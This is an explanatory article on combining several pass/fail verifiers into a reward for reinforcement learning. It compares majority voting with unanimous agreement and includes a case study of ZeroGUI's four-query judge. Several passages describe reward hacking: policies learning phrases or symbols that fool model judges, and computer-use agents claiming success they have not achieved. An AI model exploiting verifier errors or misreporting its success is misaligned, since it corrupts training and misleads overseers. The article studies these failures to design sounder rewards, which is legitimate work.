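# Majority Voting and Unanimous Agreement Among Pass/Fail Verifiers in Reinforcement Learning

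## Pass/fail verifiers, their errors and the rules for combining them

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a question several times, a check scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score is just pass or fail, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most open reasoning models now depend on it. The checks pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. One remedy is to run several checks on each answer and combine their results into a single reward. Majority voting rewards an answer if most of the checks pass it, while unanimous agreement, or the all-must-pass rule, requires every check to pass it.

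Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A verifier is a program or another model that judges a response and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

### From a pass to a training signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a round of training into four steps. The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt. The verifier scores each of them. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group, and then it adjusts the policy so that responses with above-average scores become more probable and responses with below-average scores less probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), makes the comparison with a number called the advantage:

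Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group.

If two of the eight responses in a group pass, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Their values vary slightly with the software because, as *OR Else* (2026) points out, there is more than one convention for a group's standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54.

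The rarer a pass is, the larger the advantage a passing response gets. If only one of the eight responses had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. A stricter verdict rule therefore gives fewer rewards, but each has a larger effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because prompts on which nearly all the responses get the same verdict carry extra weight. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

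The formula does not account for whether a response is correct, so if one of the two passing responses is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the right one. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models on short Python exercises, using the exercises' original tests as the verifier. In 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, depending on the model, every passing program failed a larger set of tests, so the whole upward push went to programs that failed the larger set.

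### Three kinds of verifier and their usual mistakes

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and sorts the verifiers into three kinds. Answer checkers extract the final answer from a response and compare it with a reference answer. Execution-based checkers execute the response, for example by running a program against unit tests. Model judges are language models that read the response and give a verdict.

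Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of the correct responses and passed none of the incorrect ones. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of equivalent answers that checkers fail to match, such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". In the paper's tests of three popular open-source checkers, more than 99% of the answers that passed were right, but the checkers passed only 86% of the right answers on average. That share fell as the model writing the answers got stronger.

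Unit tests tend instead to pass wrong programs, because a handful of tests misses many bugs. For MBPP, the set of Python exercises that Zhang used, the survey gives an error figure of 15.30%. This appears to be the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass, because Zhang measures a leaky task by the share of passing programs that fail a larger set of tests, roughly a hundred per exercise instead of the original three. The figure is probably also too high. Zhang audited all 2,821 apparent false passes that one of the models produced during training and confirmed only 47.57% as wrong code. Most of the others came from faults in the larger test set, such as tests that reject correct programs, or from programs that were merely slow.

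Model judges tend to pass too many incorrect responses. On MATH-500, a language model acting as verifier passed 33.6% of the incorrect responses and failed 16.2% of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi also report an exception, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which passed only 2.0% of incorrect responses but failed 39.2% of correct ones.

### Measuring the errors

The MBPP figure shows how easily one name can refer to two different error rates. A small table of counts makes the difference clear. Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, 40 of them correct, and one verifier judges them all.

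| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Incorrect responses | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The 12 incorrect responses that pass are false positives, and the 4 correct responses that fail are false negatives. Four measures follow:

- The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that pass: 12/60 = 20%. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses the same denominator.
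- The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of correct responses that pass: 36/40 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of passing responses that are correct: 36/48 = 75%.
- Youden's index, J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate: 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

Precision depends on the policy as well as the verifier. If the same verifier checks responses from a weaker policy that gets only 10 in 100 right, it passes 9 correct responses and 18 incorrect ones. Its precision drops to one third, even though both error rates stay the same.

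J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If J is negative, the verifier is more likely to pass a wrong response than a right one. On MATH-500, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the model judge. Rad and colleagues show that in GRPO, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of incorrect ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the table, 48 of the 100 responses pass, so the standard deviation is about 0.50 and the gap is 0.70/0.50 = 1.40. The policy still moves in the right direction, but the gap is about two thirds of the 2.04 that a perfect verifier would give.

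Their model therefore predicts that training improves performance, at varying speeds, when J is positive and worsens it when J is negative. They tested this by randomly corrupting test verdicts while training a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python, and the turning point was near J = 0.

J weighs false positives and false negatives equally, but one may harm training more than the other. Gupta and Joshi report that, at J = 0.3, the same experiments ended with a score of 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean verdicts. The 1.4-point difference is small and comes from one setup, but it gives some reason to prefer the stricter of two rules with equal J.

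### Majority, all-must-pass and the rules between

Under a k-of-n rule, n verifiers check the same response, and the reward is 1 if at least k of them pass it and 0 otherwise. The all-must-pass rule sets k = n. The majority rule requires more than half to pass it, so at least 2 of 3 or 3 of 5.

The most lenient rule, k = 1, rewards any response that at least one verifier passes. The "hybrid verifier" of Huang and colleagues uses this rule: a model judge rechecks the responses that the rule-based checker failed, and a pass from either is enough. On a fixed set of responses, it accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and its precision stayed above 98%.

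*Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) ranks candidate answers by the average of several model verifiers' yes/no approvals. Applying a threshold to that average would turn it into a k-of-n rule. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), one verification pass works forward through a solution and another works backward. When the system decides whether to revise a solution, it accepts the solution only if both passes judge it correct.

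*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests the all-must-pass rule more broadly. It uses six language models to judge database queries and scores every possible committee, from one judge to all six. Some single judges passed nearly all the good queries but also more than 60% of the bad ones. Requiring unanimous approval from two or three strong judges blocked a substantial fraction of the bad queries while still passing most of the good ones. However, each added judge can veto good queries as well as bad ones.

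This trade-off does not depend on how the verifiers' errors are related. On any fixed set of responses, raising k can turn passes into fails but never the reverse, so moving from majority to all-must-pass cannot raise either the false-positive rate or the true-positive rate. Whether the move helps depends on how far each rate falls. Suppose the counts in the table came from a majority vote, and the all-must-pass rule cut the false positives from 12 to 3 and the correct passes from 36 to 27. Precision, the measure that matters to someone who wants clean rewards, would rise from 75% to 90%, but J would fall from 0.70 to about 0.63.

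Majority voting needs a convention for ties, which can decide the outcome when the panel is small. The table below gives the number of passes a response needs under each rule.

| Number of verifiers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, ties fail | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority, ties pass | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All must pass | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With two verifiers and ties counted as failures, the majority rule is identical to the all-must-pass rule, so an experiment comparing them would find no difference. If ties count as passes, one pass is enough, and the majority rule becomes the most lenient rule available. In the three-judge panel of the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.1% of their judgments. If the panel had only those two judges, more than a fifth of its verdicts would depend on how ties are counted, which is a good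 reason to include a third judge.

In this literature, "majority vote" can also mean a vote among the policy's own responses, with no panel of verifiers. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), for example, the most common final answer in a group replaces the missing reference answer, and responses that agree with it receive the reward. Results about one kind of vote may not hold for the other.

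### Random errors and errors that follow a feature

Two verifiers with identical error rates can have very different effects on training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. An error is systematic if its probability depends on the specific question and response, for instance on a keyword, the answer's format, or how close a wrong number is to the right one.

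If errors are random, the 20% false-positive rate in the table stays at 20% throughout training because the policy's responses can't affect it. Suppose instead that the 12 false positives are exactly the incorrect responses that contain a certain phrase. A policy that learns to put that phrase in every response raises the false-positive rate to 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. This kind of false positive is exploitable because a feature of the response causes it and the policy can learn to produce that feature.

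*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* compares random and systematic reward errors on a single set of responses from a small model. Its score is 1 when the averaged training update agrees with the update from correct labels, and negative when the update points away from it. The score was 1.011 when 20% of the rewards were flipped at random. It fell to 0.287 when the same share was flipped according to a rule that held across prompts, and to −0.129 when the rule flipped 31%. Errors that follow a common rule add up over many responses instead of averaging out as random errors do.

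An error can repeat without being exploitable. Zhang's false positives are not random, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, but their share of the rewards did not grow over 400 training steps. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, while accuracy on new problems ended only 0.20 points below that of a model trained on the larger test set. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, and a stronger policy might find more to exploit.

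A panel is vulnerable to features that fool several verifiers at once. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false-positive rate of Llama-3-70B to 80.6% and that of Qwen2.5-72B to 66.8%. If both rates cover the same inputs, a rule requiring both judges to agree would still pass at least 47% of them (80.6 + 66.8 − 100 = 47.4).

Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical case for voting, assumes that voters err independently, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine model judges are worth about two independent ones. Egashira and colleagues report that neither J nor the average error rate, measured before training, reliably predicts how training will end. A comparison of majority voting and the all-must-pass rule therefore has to establish which gives the better reward on a fixed set of responses, and whether that rule is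 still better once a policy has trained against it.

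## Three independent verifiers: what each rule does to the error rates

On a fixed set of responses, voting helps most clearly when the verifiers err independently. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed that case in 1785 for a group voting between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, that p is above 1/2, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that, under these assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of members) is more likely to reach the right majority, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

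### Why adding voters helps

Each vote is like a toss of a coin that lands on the correct answer with probability p, so in a very large group the share of correct votes settles close to p. Because p is more than half, the majority is very likely to be correct.

To see why each step along the way helps too, add two voters to an odd-sized group. They can change the outcome only if the group had split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. A majority that was wrong by one vote becomes right if both newcomers are right, and a majority that was right by one vote becomes wrong if both are wrong. For a group of n = 2m + 1 voters, subtracting the probability of the harmful change from that of the helpful one gives

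P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) × (2p − 1)

where P(n) is the chance that a majority of n voters is right, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m voters out of n.

With p = 0.8, going from one voter to three adds 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096, which raises the chance of a correct decision from 0.8 to 0.896. Two more voters add 0.046. Only the last factor, 2p − 1, can be negative. This happens when p is below one half, and each added pair of voters then makes the majority less accurate. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%.

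### One formula, two error rates

A verifier's chance of a right verdict, p, depends on whether the response is correct. It is t, the true-positive rate, on a correct response and 1 − f on an incorrect one, where f is the false-positive rate. A version of the theorem allows for this, but it requires the voters to be independent and better than chance in each case.

The binomial formula then gives both error rates of any k-of-n rule. If each of n independent verifiers passes a response with probability x, the chance that at least k of them pass it is

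R(x) = Σ C(n, v) × x^v × (1 − x)^(n − v), summed over v from k to n

R(t) is the rule's true-positive rate and R(f) is its false-positive rate. With three verifiers, R(x) is x³ + 3x²(1 − x) under majority voting and x³ when all three must pass. The table shows the results for verifiers that each have a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2.

| Rule | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Precision if 10% are correct | Precision if 50% are correct |
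|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 31% | 80% |
| At least 1 of 3 | 0.992 | 0.488 | 0.504 | 18% | 67% |
| Majority (2 of 3) | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.792 | 49% | 90% |
| All must pass | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.504 | 88% | 98% |

Majority voting roughly halves both kinds of error. All-must-pass cuts the false-positive rate by a factor of 25, but it fails almost half of the correct responses, and its J is lower than a single verifier's.

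So majority has the higher J and all-must-pass the higher precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are correct. Majority rewards about 90 correct responses and 94 incorrect ones, while all-must-pass rewards about 51 and 7. Switching to all-must-pass therefore removes about 86 false rewards and 38 true ones, which raises precision. J falls because it compares rates instead of counts, and the 38 lost true rewards are 38% of the correct responses, while the 86 removed false rewards are under 10% of the incorrect ones.

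A real classification task shows the same ordering. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combines classifiers that label speakers at city council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision, 0.930, and accepting a label from either of two gave the highest recall, 0.854. A majority of three had the best F1 score, an average of precision and recall, at 0.832. The majority was right 87.7% of the time, only one point above the best single classifier. The three classifiers were individually right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, so their majority would have been right 94.3% of the time if their errors were independent.

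For training with GRPO, the formula from Rad and colleagues divides J by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when rewards are rare. On a prompt that the policy gets right 10% of the time, the resulting advantage gap is 2.05 under majority and 2.15 under all-must-pass. But the formula describes large groups. In a group of eight, all the responses go unrewarded 62% of the time under all-must-pass, compared with 20% under majority. When those groups are counted as having a gap of zero, the average gap is 1.69 for majority and 1.23 for all-must-pass.

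### The best threshold

Bayes' rule shows how the share of correct responses should affect the choice of k. The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a response is correct divided by the probability that it is incorrect.

If 10% of responses are correct, the odds start at 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by t/f, which is 4 in the example, because a correct response is four times as likely to get a pass as an incorrect one. A fail multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f), or 1/4. A 2-to-1 vote in favour multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, which raises them to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance that the response is correct. If half of all responses are correct, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the same vote raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%.

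A pass from a single verifier would also give 31%, since one of the two passes cancels the fail. This cancellation happens only if the verifiers are equally accurate on correct and incorrect responses. List's *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* examines this property of Condorcet's model, in which the strength of the evidence depends on the number of votes by which the majority wins, whatever the size of the group. A narrow win in a big panel is therefore weak evidence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right with probability 0.938 on average, but only 0.845 after an 8-to-6 split.

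For the general rule, let π be the share of responses that are correct, and let c be the harm of failing a correct response relative to the harm of passing an incorrect one. Rewarding a response that v of the n verifiers passed does less expected harm than failing it if

c × π/(1 − π) × (t/f)^v × [(1 − t)/(1 − f)]^(n − v) > 1

Taking logarithms and solving for v gives

v > { log[(1 − π)/(cπ)] + n × log[(1 − f)/(1 − t)] } / log[t(1 − f)/(f(1 − t))]

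and the best k is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. For the three verifiers in the example, with both errors equally harmful (c = 1), the right-hand side is 1.5 + log[(1 − π)/π]/log 16. It equals 1.5 when half of the responses are correct, so two passes are enough. When 10% are correct it is 2.29, so all three verifiers must pass the response.

| Share of responses that are correct | Best rule for three verifiers |
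|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | Reward nothing |
| 1.5% to 20% | All must pass |
| 20% to 80% | Majority |
| 80% to 98.5% | At least one pass |
| Above 98.5% | Reward everything |

If a policy improves from 10% correct to 50% during training, it crosses the 20% line, and the best rule changes from unanimity to a majority. The best rule also varies by prompt, with unanimity better for the hard ones and a majority better for the rest. If t and f are known, π can be estimated from a single verifier's pass rate, which equals f + πJ. In the example, a pass rate of 26% implies that (0.26 − 0.20)/0.60 = 10% of the responses are correct.

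The top and bottom rows show a limit of this approach. Rewarding nothing makes the fewest expected mistakes on a very hard prompt, but the policy then learns nothing. The formula minimises the harm from wrong verdicts, which is related to how much a policy learns but doesn't measure it.

Choosing k to maximise J is equivalent to setting cπ = 1 − π. When 10% of responses are correct, c is 9, so failing a correct response counts as nine times as harmful as rewarding an incorrect one. Precision, by contrast, doesn't account for how many correct responses a rule rejects. As long as t is greater than f, each extra pass makes a response more likely to be correct, so the strictest rule always has the highest precision. The right value of c for training is an open question. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares training runs with the two error rates swapped and concludes that the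 differences don't establish a general preference between precision and recall.

Economists worked out these rules for human committees. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush studied members of differing ability in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). According to *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, they found that the best rule for independent voters facing two symmetric options is a weighted majority, in which each member's vote has a weight proportional to that member's log[p/(1 − p)]. In *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984), they derived the best size of majority from the members' ability, their number and the initial bias towards the status quo, a bias that corresponds to a low π in the verifier setting. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan generalised several of the earlier results in *The Optimal Decision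 Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1997).

*First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) gives a formula that allows each member a different pair of error rates. The threshold above is the case where all members have equal ability. Weighting the votes may not gain much. In one of the paper's examples, three members err 20% of the time, two err 35% of the time, and the prior probability is 0.6. The best weighted rule gives the weaker members half a vote each and is right with probability 0.902, compared with 0.890 for a simple majority. A panel with one very good verifier and several poor ones would gain more from weights.

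### Adding more verifiers

As the panel grows, the results under the two rules move in different directions. The next table uses the same independent verifiers and assumes that 10% of responses are correct.

| Verifiers | Majority: true-positive rate | Majority: false-positive rate | Majority: precision | All must pass: true-positive rate | All must pass: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 49% | 0.512 | 88% |
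| 5 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 64% | 0.328 | 99% |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 76% | 0.210 | over 99.9% |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 90% | 0.086 | over 99.9% |

As independent verifiers are added, majority voting shrinks both error rates towards zero. Requiring every verifier to pass a response nearly eliminates false positives after the first few, and each verifier added after that mostly fails more correct responses. Eleven independent verifiers voting by majority have higher precision than three that must agree, and they pass 99% of correct responses instead of 51%. So if independent verifiers were easy to obtain, there would be little reason to require unanimity.

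A large group of verifiers rarely agrees unanimously, even when each one is very accurate. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers are on each side about 61% of the time. An all-must-pass rule with 20 such verifiers would pass only 12% of correct responses.

### When most verifiers are wrong

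Majority voting improves both error rates only if t is above one half and f is below it. The most lenient judges in *Vibe Coding on Trial* have an f above one half. If three independent judges like them each pass 98% of good queries and 60% of bad ones, a majority vote raises the false-positive rate from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowers J from 0.38 to 0.35. All-must-pass lowers the false-positive rate to 0.22 while still passing 94% of good queries, for a J of 0.73. Giving each judge a veto makes sense here because one fail is stronger evidence that a query is bad than six passes are that it is good.

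The actual committees improved far less than that. The best single judges had a J just below 0.4. Requiring two or three judges to agree raised the best J only slightly and left false-positive rates not far below 0.6. Judges that tend to pass the same bad queries would produce this pattern.

Averages can also hide the problem, because a verifier with a false-positive rate of 0.2 may still usually be wrong on some incorrect responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between Condorcet's two main assumptions, that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Votes are plausibly independent only after accounting for everything that influences several voters at once, such as shared evidence. But when cases are described in that much detail, some are misleading, and on those each voter is more likely to be wrong. With very many voters,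 the majority is then right only in the cases where each voter is more likely to be right, and in half of those where each is equally likely to be right or wrong.

Suppose that one in five incorrect responses is deceptive, and that each verifier passes deceptive responses with probability 0.8 and other incorrect responses with probability 0.05. The 0.8 figure is about the rate at which single symbols and stock phrases fooled Llama-3-70B in the survey by Gupta and Joshi. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20, and the verifiers still err independently on any given response. But a majority of three passes 90% of the deceptive responses, compared with 80% for a single verifier.

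The majority's overall false-positive rate is now 0.185, hardly better than a single verifier's 0.20. For all-must-pass it is 0.10, about thirteen times the 0.008 in the original example. If 10% of responses are correct and the true-positive rates stay the same, precision is 35% under majority and 36% under all-must-pass, so unanimity's large advantage has almost disappeared. Adding more verifiers of the same kind wouldn't restore it. Out of every 1,000 responses, 100 are correct and 180 are deceptive, and every verifier passes both kinds at the same rate, so no k-of-n rule can separate them or raise precision above 100/280, or 36%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives reason to expect that verifiers in real panels share errors in this way.

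## ZeroGUI: asking one model four times and requiring agreement

The easiest way to build a panel of verifiers is to ask one model the same question several times. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used such a panel to train computer-use agents, which are models that operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots and clicking, scrolling and typing. An attempt earned a reward only if the same judge passed it all four times. The paper reports precision and recall with and without the vote, which is enough to check whether the four answers behaved as if they were independent.

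### How the training works

Success on a computer task is hard to check automatically. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks, uses hand-written scripts to inspect files and settings after each attempt, and writing such scripts for a large training set would take a lot of work. Yang and colleagues used no human labels for training. They had GPT-4o write more than 4,000 tasks for an Ubuntu desktop and trained on 725 of them. Some tasks were deliberately impossible, and the correct response to those was to output "FAIL".

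The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that takes images and text. It received the task instruction and every screenshot from the attempt. ZeroGUI prompted it to describe what success would look like, analyze each screenshot, and then score the final state 1 or 0. ZeroGUI left out the agent's own commentary because agents sometimes claim success they haven't achieved.

ZeroGUI queried the judge four times at temperature 1.0 and gave a reward of 1 only if all four scores were 1. Temperature controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word, and at a temperature of zero the four answers would be nearly identical.

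GRPO then compared 64 attempts at the same task, and every action in an attempt received that attempt's advantage. The team filtered out tasks on which all attempts had the same reward. In a second stage, they trained the agent on the benchmark's test tasks, still using the judge's verdicts rather than the benchmark's scripts.

The main agent, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, improved from 17.7% to 20.2% on OSWorld, or to 18.2% with the first stage alone. On the possible tasks, it improved from 11.3% to 15.8%. These scores imply that its accuracy at recognising the 30 impossible tasks fell from about 90% to about 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge lacked enough knowledge of particular programs to identify what they can't do.

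ZeroGUI describes its voting rule inconsistently. The overview figure's caption refers to majority voting, and the method section allows either rule, but the implementation section and the appendix both specify unanimous agreement. The results below therefore most likely come from requiring all four verdicts to pass (n = 4).

### What the vote changed

To test the design, Yang and colleagues labelled a random sample of attempts by hand and measured the precision and recall of several versions of the judge. They also trained a separate agent with each version and tested the agents on OSWorld's "Daily" tasks, which cover Chrome, Thunderbird and the VLC media player.

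| What the judge received | Verdict | Precision | Recall | Task success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and the agent's commentary | One query | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| Screenshots only | One query | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Screenshots only | Four queries, all must pass | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Success after training rose with precision, even though recall fell. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more damage than false negatives. They argue that a positive reward gives the policy more specific information about how to improve than a negative reward does, so rewarding failed attempts distorts its learning more than marking successful ones as failures.

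GRPO's arithmetic supports only part of this. If 6 of 64 attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of about +3.1 and each failing one about −0.3, so a false positive is strongly reinforced. But a correct attempt that the judge wrongly fails loses about the same amount of reinforcement, so the formula alone doesn't make either error worse.

The ablation is also inconclusive. Yang and colleagues don't state how many attempts they labelled, but the counts can be estimated from the published percentages. The smallest number of successful attempts that fits all the recall figures is 47, and with that number the precision figures also match whole-number counts. The true sample could be larger, in which case the counts below would grow roughly in proportion.

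| Version of the judge | Correct attempts passed | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent's commentary | 35 | 44 | 12 | 56 |
| One query | 29 | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| Four queries, all must pass | 24 | 15 | 23 | 38 |

The vote removed 10 false positives and added 5 false negatives, so the judge made fewer mistakes overall. Including the agent's commentary added 19 false positives and removed only 6 false negatives. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the setups would rank the same way on task success as they do on total mistakes.

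The gain from voting is also small, at 1.6 percentage points on tasks from three programs. Yang and colleagues report no spread for the ablation, but on the full benchmark, where they averaged four runs, the standard deviation for the UI-TARS agents was about one point. A difference of 1.6 points on a subset could easily be chance, so the result is only weak evidence that four unanimous verdicts are better than one. It is also no evidence that unanimity is better than a majority, because they trained no agent with a majority vote in either the main ablation or the appendix.

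It is also unclear whether the vote raised J. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stricter judge raises precision if the false-positive rate falls by a larger proportion than the true-positive rate, but raises J only if the false-positive rate falls by more percentage points.

In ZeroGUI, the vote lowered the true-positive rate by 5/47, or about 0.11, and the false-positive rate by 10 divided by the unknown number of incorrect attempts. J therefore rose only if there were fewer than 94 incorrect attempts, meaning the agent succeeded more than a third of the time. If it instead succeeded 17.7% of the time, its starting score on OSWorld, J fell from about 0.50 to 0.44. The formula from Rad and colleagues would then give the same advantage gap, 1.25, with and without the vote. The generated tasks may have been easier than OSWorld's, so J could have risen or fallen.

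### Were the four answers independent?

If the four verdicts were independent and every correct attempt had the same 61.7% chance of passing each query, recall would be about 14% (0.617⁴). The measured recall was 51.1%. In the reconstructed sample, 24 of the 47 correct attempts passed all four queries, compared with about 7 expected under independence. The four queries reduced recall only as much as 1.4 independent queries would have.

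Requiring four passes cut false positives from 25 to 15, or by 40%, whereas independent verdicts would have cut them by more than 80%. The 40% figure doesn't depend on the reconstructed counts, because a judge with precision P and recall R produces R × (1 − P)/P false positives per correct attempt, which is 0.53 for one query and 0.32 for four. The sample must contain at least 44 incorrect attempts for every 47 correct ones, because that many incorrect attempts passed when the judge received the agent's commentary. A single query therefore passed at most 25/44, or 57%, of the incorrect attempts, and three further independent queries would have kept at most 0.57³, or about 18%, of those errors.

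These calculations from the published table assume that both versions judged the same attempts with the same prompt, and that the single query also used a temperature of 1.0. Yang and colleagues don't report that query's temperature. The sample is also small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 7 and 24.

The judge model's four answers about any one attempt were sampled separately and were probably independent. But some attempts mislead the judge every time, like the deceptive responses in the three-verifier example. If a screenshot seems to show a saved file when the agent never saved it, asking the judge again adds no evidence.

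The counts fit a simple model in which the judge always passes some attempts, never passes others, and passes the rest half the time. About 23 of the correct attempts would always pass, 11 would pass half the time, and 12 or 13 would never pass. Among the incorrect attempts, about 14 would always pass and 23 would pass half the time. Requiring four passes removes most of the attempts that pass half the time, but no number of queries would remove the 14 incorrect attempts that always pass. Precision under unanimity therefore couldn't rise above about 63%, barely more than the 61.5% achieved with four queries.

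Under the same model, the missing comparison, a majority of at least three out of four, would have a precision of about 56% and a recall of about 57%. Both fall between the results for one query and for unanimity. These rough figures depend on the coin-toss assumption, which is only an illustration.

Li and colleagues measured how unanimous and majority voting behave as the number of votes grows, using a fixed set of 1,409 attempts and a judging system built on one model, Qwen3-VL-235B. When every vote had to be a pass, precision rose at first and then levelled off, while recall kept falling almost in a straight line, so adding votes eventually rejected more correct attempts without making the rewards much cleaner. Majority voting had steadier accuracy, though its recall dipped when the number of votes was even, because a tie counted as a fail. They recommend majority voting as a general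 default and unanimity for uses such as building fine-tuning datasets, where accepting a failed attempt does more harm than losing a good one. They didn't train agents under the different voting rules.

### What later projects did

Several later projects also train computer-use agents with model judges, but use other designs instead of requiring four answers to agree. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compares ZeroGUI's voting judge with WebJudge, which lists the checkpoints a task requires, summarises what changed between screenshots, and then gives a verdict. On attempts at 500 tasks, WebJudge agreed with human experts 90.0% of the time and ZeroGUI's judge 76.6%. The researchers built their reward on WebJudge. The two judges differ in much more than voting, so the comparison is weak evidence about unanimity, but it does suggest that a better-organised single judgment can be more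 accurate than repeated ones.

*LiteGUI* (2026) uses a newer model, Qwen3-VL-32B, at temperature zero, where repeated queries would add almost nothing. Its judgments of which attempts were high quality had 81.2% precision and 94.5% recall against human labels. The researchers interpret the lower precision as a sign of optimistic bias and caution that the test doesn't rule out reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the judging among four agents with different jobs. They report that agents trained on SeekJudge's verdicts do at least as well as those trained on rule-based rewards.

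The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo's AI lab, describes training a phone agent with a reward that still uses several queries to one judge, but is based on a majority vote instead of unanimity. To score its benchmark, the lab requires several judges with different rule sets to agree unanimously, and human experts decide the cases on which the judges split. Unanimity makes sense for a benchmark because a person can resolve disagreements, whereas during training a split vote under that rule becomes a reward of zero.

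The lab also tested a more reliable reward. Its earlier judge gave each attempt one overall verdict, and an attempt could pass by meeting any one of several conditions. The new judge required every condition on a list to hold, with each condition tied to a particular screenshot, and it judged each attempt five times. Task success after training rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. The lab made both changes together, so the 4.9-point gain can't be credited to voting alone, and the stricter conditions may account for most of it. A new condition can direct the judge to a mistake that the overall verdict missed, which repeating the same query doesn't do.

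Requiring every condition to hold can also reject most successful attempts. The full version of Li and colleagues' system splits an attempt into milestones, about seven on average, checks each one, and then has a final judge weigh the results. When they removed the final judge and required every milestone to pass, recall fell from 82.3% to 5.0%, and precision fell slightly, from 92.8% to 89.7%. Agents often make a mistake partway through a task and then recover, so a failed milestone doesn't mean that the attempt failed. Requiring every condition to pass works only if a successful attempt has to meet all of them.

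## CUARewardBench: majority, unanimity and abstention on the same attempts

*CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies several voting rules to the same verdicts on the same attempts, a comparison that ZeroGUI lacks. It uses 272 attempts at OSWorld tasks by seven computer-use agents, of which human annotators labelled 139 as successes and 133 as failures. An attempt counted as a success only if it left the computer in the state the instruction described, without harmful side effects.

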